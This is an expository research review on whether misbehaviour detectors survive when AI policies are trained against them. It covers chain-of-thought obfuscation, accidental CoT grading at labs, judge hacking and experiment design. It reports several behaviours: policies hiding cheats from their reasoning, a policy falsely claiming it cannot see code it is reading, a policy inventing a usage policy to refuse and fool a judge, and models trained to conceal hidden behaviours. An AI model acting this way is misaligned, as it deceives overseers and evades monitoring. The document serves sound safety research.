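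Take the same reward as in Aether's experiment, $r_{\text{task}}-\lambda S_A$, with a detector A that reads only the output. Let $g_{\text{CoT}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ be the changes to the policy's weights that would make its chain of thought and its output more likely. Leaving out details such as the learning rate, the update for one answer is

$$(r_{\text{task}}-\lambda S_A)(g_{\text{CoT}}+g_{\text{out}})=r_{\text{task}}(g_{\text{CoT}}+g_{\text{out}})-\lambda S_A\,g_{\text{out}}-\lambda S_A\,g_{\text{CoT}}$$

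The term $-\lambda S_A\,g_{\text{out}}$ makes suspicious outputs less likely, as the developer intended. But the same weights also produce the chain of thought, so a policy that learns to produce innocent-looking outputs may start to produce innocent-looking reasoning too. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover.

The term $-\lambda S_A\,g_{\text{CoT}}$ applies the penalty to the reasoning, even though the reasoning is not part of A's input. This causes conditional spillover. The output depends on the reasoning before it, so training reinforces reasoning that tends to produce outputs that A scores as innocent. If the reasoning did not influence A's score, this term would average to zero.

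Suppose a policy cheats on every task and always earns a task reward of 1. Its reasoning mentions the cheat half the time. Detector A flags 80% of the outputs whose reasoning mentions the cheat and 20% of the rest. If each flag subtracts 1 from the reward, the average reward is 0.2 when the reasoning mentions the cheat and 0.8 when it doesn't, so training favors leaving the cheat out of the reasoning.

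Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each form. "Mind & Face", an idea from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model (the mind) to write the chain of thought and another (the face) to write the output. Learning to write innocent outputs then changes only the face. "Reward targeting" deletes the term $-\lambda S_A\,g_{\text{CoT}}$. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would then earn 1, and training would favor neither. Each remedy leaves the other form of spillover in place, so the team also combined them:

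| Run | Reward for the reasoning | Reward for the output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Task | Task | Shared |
| Penalty | Task and penalty | Task and penalty | Shared |
| Reward targeting | Task | Task and penalty | Shared |
| Mind & Face | Task and penalty | Task and penalty | Separate |
| Both remedies | Task | Task and penalty | Separate |

### Three environments

The team ran these comparisons in three environments and averaged each result over ten runs. Detector B applied the same test as the penalty, but to the chain of thought, and its result was never used in the reward.

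In the first environment, Qwen3-8B solved puzzles in a computer terminal and submitted its answers to a checking script. The researchers randomized the correct answers, so the only reliable way to succeed was to read them in the script. One version of the penalty checked for the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script, and another used a language model to judge whether the output mentioned reading the code. With either penalty, Qwen3-8B still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned the script less often. Combining the two remedies eliminated the spillover and kept the reward high.

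In the second environment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized for writing out the expanded derivative. The expanded form disappeared from both the reasoning and the output. The combined remedies restored most of it to the reasoning at the same reward. A commenter on *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, the team's post about the paper, objected that B had missed nothing, because the policy had stopped writing the expanded form, which was the unwanted behavior. One of the researchers agreed that this was a large change in reasoning rather than obfuscation.

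The third environment gave Qwen3-4B a question with a randomized answer and a hint that revealed it. A language model penalized outputs that mentioned the hint. The policy kept using the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning. Each of the two remedies kept the hint visible to B, the held-out detector, but reduced the training reward. With both together, the reward was close to zero.

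Mind & Face also needs more computing power, because the developer has to keep two models in memory and the face has to process the mind's text before it can continue. The team's unoptimized runs took 30% longer, and the team put the upper limit at twice the normal compute. A developer could instead try to restore monitorability after it is lost. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models with degraded reasoning and trained them to strengthen the statistical link between chain of thought and output. This recovered most or all of the lost monitorability.

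### When the task requires reasoning

Before the paper, the team published an early version of the terminal experiment, with a smaller model, as *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. A language-model judge scored the reasoning for discussing the script, and this score fell from about 0.32 to 0.13. The policy passed 82.6% of tasks with the penalty and 93.8% without it. In some outputs, it claimed that it could not see the script's code, even though it was reading that code in the same turn.

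The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah responded to the research note by arguing that the cheat needed little or no reasoning, so the policy lost nothing by leaving that reasoning out. He added that the researchers had made the task impossible to solve honestly and designed the reward to cause obfuscation. He also thought the lower pass rate might mean that policies with obfuscated reasoning perform worse. Marks accepted the caveats but reported a run four times as long, in which the judge's score fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%. In that one run, the reasoning became less revealing without a further loss in performance.

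Drori and colleagues say their results are compatible with earlier findings that policies do not seem to hide reasoning they need. Their policies left out steps they did not have to write down, or wrote things that contradicted what they had done. In the numerical example, suppose the policy needs written reasoning to do the task well, and silent reasoning succeeds only 10% of the time. Silent reasoning then earns 0.1 − 0.2, or −0.1, while open reasoning still earns 0.2, so training now favors open reasoning. With a penalty of 2 per flag, silent reasoning would earn more again (−0.3 against −0.6), but the policy would then usually fail at the task instead of succeeding in secret.

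Yong and colleagues found some support for this in their experiment with personas. Their measure of monitorability was 0.16 lower than for the original model on hidden physics questions that the model could answer without a chain of thought, but only 0.07 lower on questions that required one.

However, a task that requires reasoning may not require any reasoning about the misbehavior. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models difficult medical diagnoses that they almost never got right without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the reasoning almost never mentioned its influence. The models needed many written steps to reach a diagnosis, but they could take the patient's sex into account without writing that they had done so. A policy could also write pages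 of necessary reasoning about a program and never mention why it chose to leave a flaw in it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the misbehavior itself takes many consecutive steps of thought.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. This put more direct pressure on the chain of thought than spillover does, because the reasoning itself could affect the grade. OpenAI found the error in 2026 with a new automated system.

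OpenAI had two main reasons to think the damage was small. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards graders gave, and scores on the company's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research agreed that this makes a large effect unlikely, but pointed out that a small one could still matter. Graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grades. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 1% of those episodes would contain about 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more reinforcement learning than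 in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

The tests could also miss damage to rare statements in the chain of thought. In one of Redwood's scenarios, the policy mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks those episodes down. The policy learns to stop mentioning the goals, but its monitorability score stays the same because nothing else about its reasoning changes. OpenAI had run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, and all but one had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found these experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare admissions of bad intent might respond differently to training.

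The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused, and estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress mentions of misaligned goals or had learned something similarly worrying. Fine-tuning on text from earlier models and ordinary spillover from training on outputs may each have done more harm than the accidental grading. So a ban on grading the chain of thought is not enough to keep it reliable as a held-out check.

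Anthropic has made similar mistakes several times. It traced the error that affected about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview to computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks, but does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents: a smaller technical error near the end of training for Opus 4.6 and a miscommunication that exposed Opus 4's reasoning. According to Webull, a brokerage that also publishes news, Anthropic disclosed another leak in August 2026 that affected at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

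Redwood suggests two ways to catch such errors. One is to inspect exactly what the reward function receives in 100 random episodes. This would almost certainly reveal an error that affects 8% of episodes, but has only about a 1% chance of revealing one that affects 0.01%. The other is to change only the chain of thought in many episodes and see whether the reward changes. A computer can do this on a large scale, but it detects only direct grading. It would miss conditional spillover, because there the reward function never reads the reasoning.

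## Which measures predict that the second detector survives

No published study appears to test whether a measure taken before training predicts how well detector B works afterward. The closest evidence comes from studies of reward models and language-model judges. Researchers have trained policies against one reward model or judge and scored the results with another, and a few have tried to predict what a policy would exploit.

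Each candidate measure relies on an assumption about how training changes the policy:

| Measure | Predicts survival if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate or phi | the mix of misbehavior stays the same | a rare kind becomes common |
| Conditional detection probability | A's present misses grow in their present proportions | training favors some of A's misses over others |
| B's catch rate where A's scores are lowest | the policy moves toward the least suspicious answers it already gives | the policy learns something new |
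| B's catch rate on searched cases | the search finds the tricks that training would find | training goes further than the search |
| Shared origin | only detectors built alike have the same flaws | detectors built differently learn the same shortcut |
| Transfer slope from a trial run | a long run continues as the short one began | a later trick replaces the first |

### Agreement on fixed cases

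The joint miss rate and phi have the same value whichever detector the developer trains against, so neither can predict whether evasion carries over more in one direction than the other. In the Aether experiment, evasion of a strong detector carried over almost fully to a weak one, while evasion of the weak detector carried over much less to the strong one.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a weaker version of this pattern. He trained small policies on grade-school math problems and rewarded answers that a language-model judge accepted as correct. He then showed a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. A score of 0 means that Llama accepted these answers no more often than it accepted wrong answers before training, and 1 means that it accepted all of them. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 for one policy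 and −0.18 for the other. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of these were correct answers that the marking script had misread.

Agreement before policy training also failed to predict the outcome in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, had labeled the training data for the other judges, and the researchers measured how closely each of them agreed with it on 738 ordinary answers. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap in agreement between judges that reasoned before scoring and judges that didn't, but the two kinds still had very different effects on the policies trained with them.

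The held-out judge survived training against a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but not training against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The model trained against the reasoning judge refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and then judged its own refusal appropriate. This worked on the held-out judge even though its prompt included a rule against manipulative answers. A developer who compared the two pairs of judges by their agreement on ordinary answers would have had little reason to expect such different results.

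### The misses that training favors

The conditional detection probability does depend on direction, but it gives every one of A's misses equal weight. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show why that is a mistake. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept junk, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The team planted 14 kinds of junk answer in the policy's fine-tuning data at different rates. Before reinforcement learning began, they calculated for each kind

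$$\text{exposure}=P(\text{policy produces it})\times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

This suggests weighting B's catch rate by exposure to A. For example, a policy might use one trick in 2% of its answers and another in 0.5%. Detector A misses the first 60% of the time and the second 90% of the time, while B catches 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The conditional detection probability is 68%. But the first trick's exposure is 1.2% of answers, against 0.45% for the second, so training should amplify the first trick first, and B would then catch about 90% of the misbehavior.

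That forecast may not last. Lyu and colleagues ran four experiments in which the judge accepted the higher-exposure pattern less often than the other. The higher-exposure pattern was dominant at first in all four, but the other had replaced it by step 300 in three. If the same happened here, B's catch rate would drop to about 10%, and the 68% would describe neither the early stage nor the later one. Exposure is still the best-tested predictor of what a policy will exploit first, at least for planted tricks and one small policy. Nobody has yet combined it with a second judge's errors to predict whether that judge survives.

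### Low scores and searched cases

Optimization pushes a policy toward A's extreme scores, and an average over all cases can hide what happens there. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes this criticism of the usual practice of comparing two reward models by their mean scores, and compares their whole score distributions instead. Two detectors can still have identical distributions but give their lowest scores to different answers, so the developer needs B's catch rate on the cases that A scores lowest. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) offers some indirect support for looking at the worst cases. It cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict the quality of the resulting policies better than average performance does.

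Tests on fixed answers seem to be a better guide to how a reward model performs in selection than in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, it found that it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model lineage.

B's catch rate on searched cases should do better, because the search applies pressure against A. But picking the best of *n* answers applies much less of it than reinforcement learning usually does. The standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point is the KL divergence, in units called nats. *Helping or Herding?* gives an upper limit for best-of-*n* selection:

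$$KL\le \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For the best of 100 answers, this distance is 3.6 nats. In two of his pairings, Wang recorded the distance at which the judge had started to accept 30% of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. It was 5.0 to 7.3 nats for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a 3-billion-parameter judge, and 13.5 to 15.8 nats for a larger policy against a 7-billion-parameter judge. A best-of-*n* search would need at least 400 samples per task to reach 5 nats and about 2 million to reach 13.5, so it covers only the early part of a training run against a good detector. A searcher that learns from A's scores can reach greater distances, and its cases should be a better guide.

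### Correlated proxies and distance

Laidlaw and colleagues have the clearest theory of why a correlation measured beforehand can vanish. They define a proxy as any score that has a positive correlation *r* with the real goal across the situations and actions of a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the real goal than the reference policy. Under this definition, the proxy and the real goal can disagree completely in situations that the reference policy rarely reaches, and optimization tends to lead the new policy into those situations.

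Their main theorem limits the damage by limiting the distance from the reference policy. With both changes in standard deviations, and χ² as the distance,

$$\Delta_{\text{goal}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

When *r* is 0.6 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation, the goal must have improved by at least 0.2 if χ² is 1.2, but it could have fallen by as much as 1 if χ² is 4.

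Laidlaw and colleagues wanted the correlation between proxy and goal to last, but a developer who holds back detector B does not want that. If the proxy is A's verdict of innocence and the goal is B's, their theorem guarantees that fooling A also partly fools B when the policy stays close to the reference policy. Further from the reference policy, B may do better or worse than the correlation suggests.

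Distance does put a ceiling on B's losses, whatever the correlation. If χ² compares the misbehavior after training with the misbehavior before it, the same kind of argument gives

$$P(B\text{ misses after training})\ \le\ p_B+\sqrt{p_B(1-p_B)\,\chi^2}$$

The guarantee covers only training that changes the policy very little. If a detector starts with a 10% miss rate, its miss rate can rise to at most 25% at a χ² of 0.25, 40% at 1 and 100% at 9. In the worked table, keeping only the cases that A misses already gives a χ² of 9, and χ² becomes infinite if the trained policy uses a trick that the original policy never used.

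In practice, limiting the distance from the reference policy helps more than these bounds guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues tested distance penalties in five simulated environments, and with well-chosen settings the trained policy did better than the reference policy on the real goal in all five. One environment resembled a two-detector test, because a small reward model was used to train the language model and a larger one represented the real goal. The larger model's average score fell from 16.4 for the reference policy to 9.2 after training without a penalty, so it survived well enough to detect the damage. With a χ² penalty, the score was 16.9. The researchers did not train against the larger model because they found that a policy could hack it too under enough pressure.

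### Shared origin

Developers can check whether two detectors share training data, a base model or inputs without running either one. The best evidence that such overlap matters comes from *Helping or Herding?*. The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and model size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary data. For the largest size on a summarization task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

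They then trained policies against one reward model and, every 2,000 steps, checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked the policies' new answers. Agreement fell during training, and it was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining than for pairs that differed only in fine-tuning. Knowing whether two reward models shared pretraining therefore helped predict how much they would agree after policy training, which their accuracy on ordinary data could not do.

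This measure did not predict the worst failures. Policies trained for helpfulness began writing about half their answers as lists, and summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Reward models with different pretraining all gave these outputs high scores. A developer would not have found the list problem in the preference data either, because about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists.

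These failures also limited ensembles, in which several reward models score each answer and the policy trains on a combined score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways of combining scores, taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Both prevented overoptimization when the ensemble picked the best of several answers. With reinforcement learning they reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty on distance from the starting policy. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles with varied pretraining did best, but that no ensemble stopped a hack that all its members scored highly. On summaries picked by the largest models, ensembles with varied pretraining won 90% of comparisons with the original policy, against 87.3% for ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models.

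A direct link between A and B, such as training A to imitate B, may be especially dangerous. In the study with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, that judge (A) had learned to score by imitating the written reasoning of the held-out judge (B). The policy's high scores from B depended on this step, perhaps because it made A partly a copy of B.

For models whose makers disclose little, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate similarity from text alone. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 language models and compressed the answers, separately and in pairs. If *C* is the size of a compressed file, the distance between answers *x* and *y* is

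$$NCD=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Two answers that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. The more patterns the answers share, the smaller the combined file. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could reproduce by putting the same bytes in random order.

Pairs of models whose text was more distant shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The partial rank correlation was negative on every benchmark and averaged −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The effect is consistent but small, equivalent to about 5% of the variation in ranks. The models did not change during the study, so the result concerns independence on fixed cases, and we don't know whether text distance predicts that the second detector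 survives.

Model family alone seems to be a poor predictor, since its effect in Jha's backdoor tests lost statistical significance when he added two detectors. The detectors' inputs may matter more. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) attacked AI systems that approve payments, and every reliable method of getting a fraud approved worked only on the systems that read the falsified source. But because of feedback spillover, different inputs don't guarantee that the second detector survives during training.

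For probes, when a probe is fitted may matter more than its origin. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models against detectors and then fitted a new linear probe from scratch on the original probe-training data. The new probe had nearly the same origin as the old one, yet it separated harmful from benign text almost as well as a probe on the untouched model. Some later layers became harder to read, but only when the researchers had kept retraining the detector during fine-tuning. The test used held-out text of the same kind as the probe's training data, so it shows that the activations still carried the distinction, but not that the new probe would catch whatever misbehavior the policy had learned to produce.

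### A small trial run

A short training run against A, with B scoring the results, is the closest measure to a full training run, because the policy can learn tricks that no sample or search contained. In theory, the transfer slope from such a run should be the best predictor. Nobody has tested whether slopes from short runs match those from long ones, and three findings suggest ways they could differ.

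The run may end too early to produce failures that B can score. Wang ran his smaller policy against his strongest judge four times. Only one run reached the point where the judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would once have rejected, and that took 119 steps. A 100-step trial would have produced no failures of that size.

The tasks may be too easy. In the main runs with planted junk, Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. When honest answers seldom succeed, a successful trick stands out from the other attempts, so the training algorithm reinforces it more strongly, about 2.6 times as much in their experiment.

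The model may also replace its first successful trick with another. In the runs where this happened, the switch came 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first success, so a developer should continue a trial well past the point where A first fails. Even then, the slope will be imprecise if A's scores have barely changed, as happened with Aether's strong detectors.

### The missing experiment

A commenter in an online debate about training against detectors proposed a way to measure survival: take several methods of detecting misalignment, train a model against one of them, and measure how much less it misbehaves and how much worse the other methods get at catching the misbehavior that remains. Comparing predictors also requires measurements before training. With six detectors, the full experiment could go as follows:

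1. Set each detector's threshold and leave it fixed. Wong and colleagues set theirs to allow 5% false alarms, separately for each judge and environment, because judges use different parts of a 0-to-10 scale.
2. Calculate every candidate measure for all 30 ordered pairs.
3. Train against each detector in turn. Four environments and five random seeds would take 120 runs, plus 20 controls with no penalty.
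4. Score confirmed misbehavior from the trained policies with the five held-out detectors, and record each one's miss rate at the old threshold. Record false alarms too, and the miss rate after resetting the threshold, to separate evasion from degradation.
5. Correlate each earlier measure with B's later miss rate.

The 30 pairs are far from independent, because each detector appears in ten of them. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation would have to reach 0.36 with 30 independent pairs and 0.81 with six. The actual threshold lies somewhere between. Tieman and Markou had the same problem with 703 pairs from 38 models, so they resampled models instead of pairs. With six detectors, a simple alternative is to rearrange their names in the table of earlier measures in all 720 possible orders and recalculate the correlation for each. If the real order gives the highest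 correlation, the p-value is 1/720, or about 0.0014.

Every measure should also beat a plain baseline, such as B's miss rate before training. A measure chosen from many may beat the baseline only on the data used to choose it. Wang tried eight predictors of how deeply a policy would fool its own judge, using eight combinations of policy and judge. His selection rule picked a predictor with a rank correlation of 0.95, against 0.76 for the judge's ordinary accuracy (AUROC). On three new judges, accuracy gave the right order and the chosen predictor did not, but three judges are too few to show which is better, since a random order would be right one time in six. Testing seven useless measures at the 5% level gives a 30% chance that at least one looks significant, if the tests are independent.

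For the same reason, researchers should record their predictions before training and test them in environments they did not use to choose the measure. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before training for ten additional runs and named the first pattern exploited in nine. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) addressed a related problem, predicting which activation detectors would degrade after ordinary model updates, and tested its predictor on updates and models it had not seen. On unseen families of updates, the predictor scored 0.72 for ranking the detectors, against 0.58 for a simple lookup table. On an unseen model the scores were 0.67 and 0.64, but the study had only two models. An experiment on survival would therefore need several policies as well as several environments.

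Some runs will produce no misbehavior, so B's miss rate can't be calculated for them. Leaving these runs out would hide one of the main advantages of a strong A, so the researchers should also report how often each detector prevented misbehavior altogether.

### Using AuditBench

The commenter suggested running the experiment on the models from *AuditBench*, a benchmark for alignment audits (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 56 language models has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess. Researchers know each model's hidden behavior, so they could choose a predictor using ten of the behaviors and test it on the other four.

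The benchmark may already contain a small example of transfer. Asking a model whether it has a hidden behavior is a crude detector, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained models against it using two methods. The more effective method, a preference-based one called KTO, cut confessions from about 51% to 2% in models that had learned their behavior from synthetic documents, and from about 9% to 1% in models that had learned it from transcripts. Models trained with KTO were also substantially harder to audit with the other tools than models trained with the less effective method.

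AuditBench would need some adapting, though. In its main test, an AI agent investigates a model with one of 13 sets of tools and makes up to ten guesses about what the model is hiding. Each investigation judges a whole model, so a table of joint misses would have only 56 cases, one per model. The agent can also ignore or misread good evidence that a tool finds, so a drop in the agent's success would not show that the tool had stopped working. And running a full investigation for each of thousands of reward calculations would take a lot of compute. It would be more practical to keep the models and replace the investigations with detectors that score single transcripts.

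### Holding one out or training against all

The proposal came out of a dispute about whether developers need to hold a detector out of training. One participant argued that, with enough diverse detectors, it might be safe to train against all of them, because good behavior could be easier to learn than misbehavior that evades every detector. They agreed that held-out detectors are valuable, but thought it might be worth settling for evaluation detectors that resemble the training ones if that allowed much better training. They also doubted that a model would behave well in high-stakes situations if developers never trained it on anything close to them.

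The critic replied that holding out a measurement is standard practice throughout machine learning, and that a developer who gives it up should admit it is in a desperate position. The critic also worried that companies would gradually start training against the chain of thought to fix everyday product problems, and then be unable to use it to catch serious scheming.

Training against several reward models worked better than training against one, but the ensembles still rewarded lists and long summaries, and people had to look outside the ensemble to notice.

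Suppose training against A alone leaves hidden misbehavior in 20 of 100 policies, and B catches 60% of those with no false alarms. After the developer discards the 12 that B flags, 8 of the remaining 88 policies misbehave, or 9%. Training against both detectors is safer if it would leave hidden misbehavior in only 5 of 100. It is also safer at 15 in 100 if B's catch rate falls to 20% during training against A alone, because 16 of the 96 policies that pass B would then misbehave, or 17%. But a developer who trains against both can't tell 5 in 100 from 50 in 100, since both detectors' scores would be low either way.
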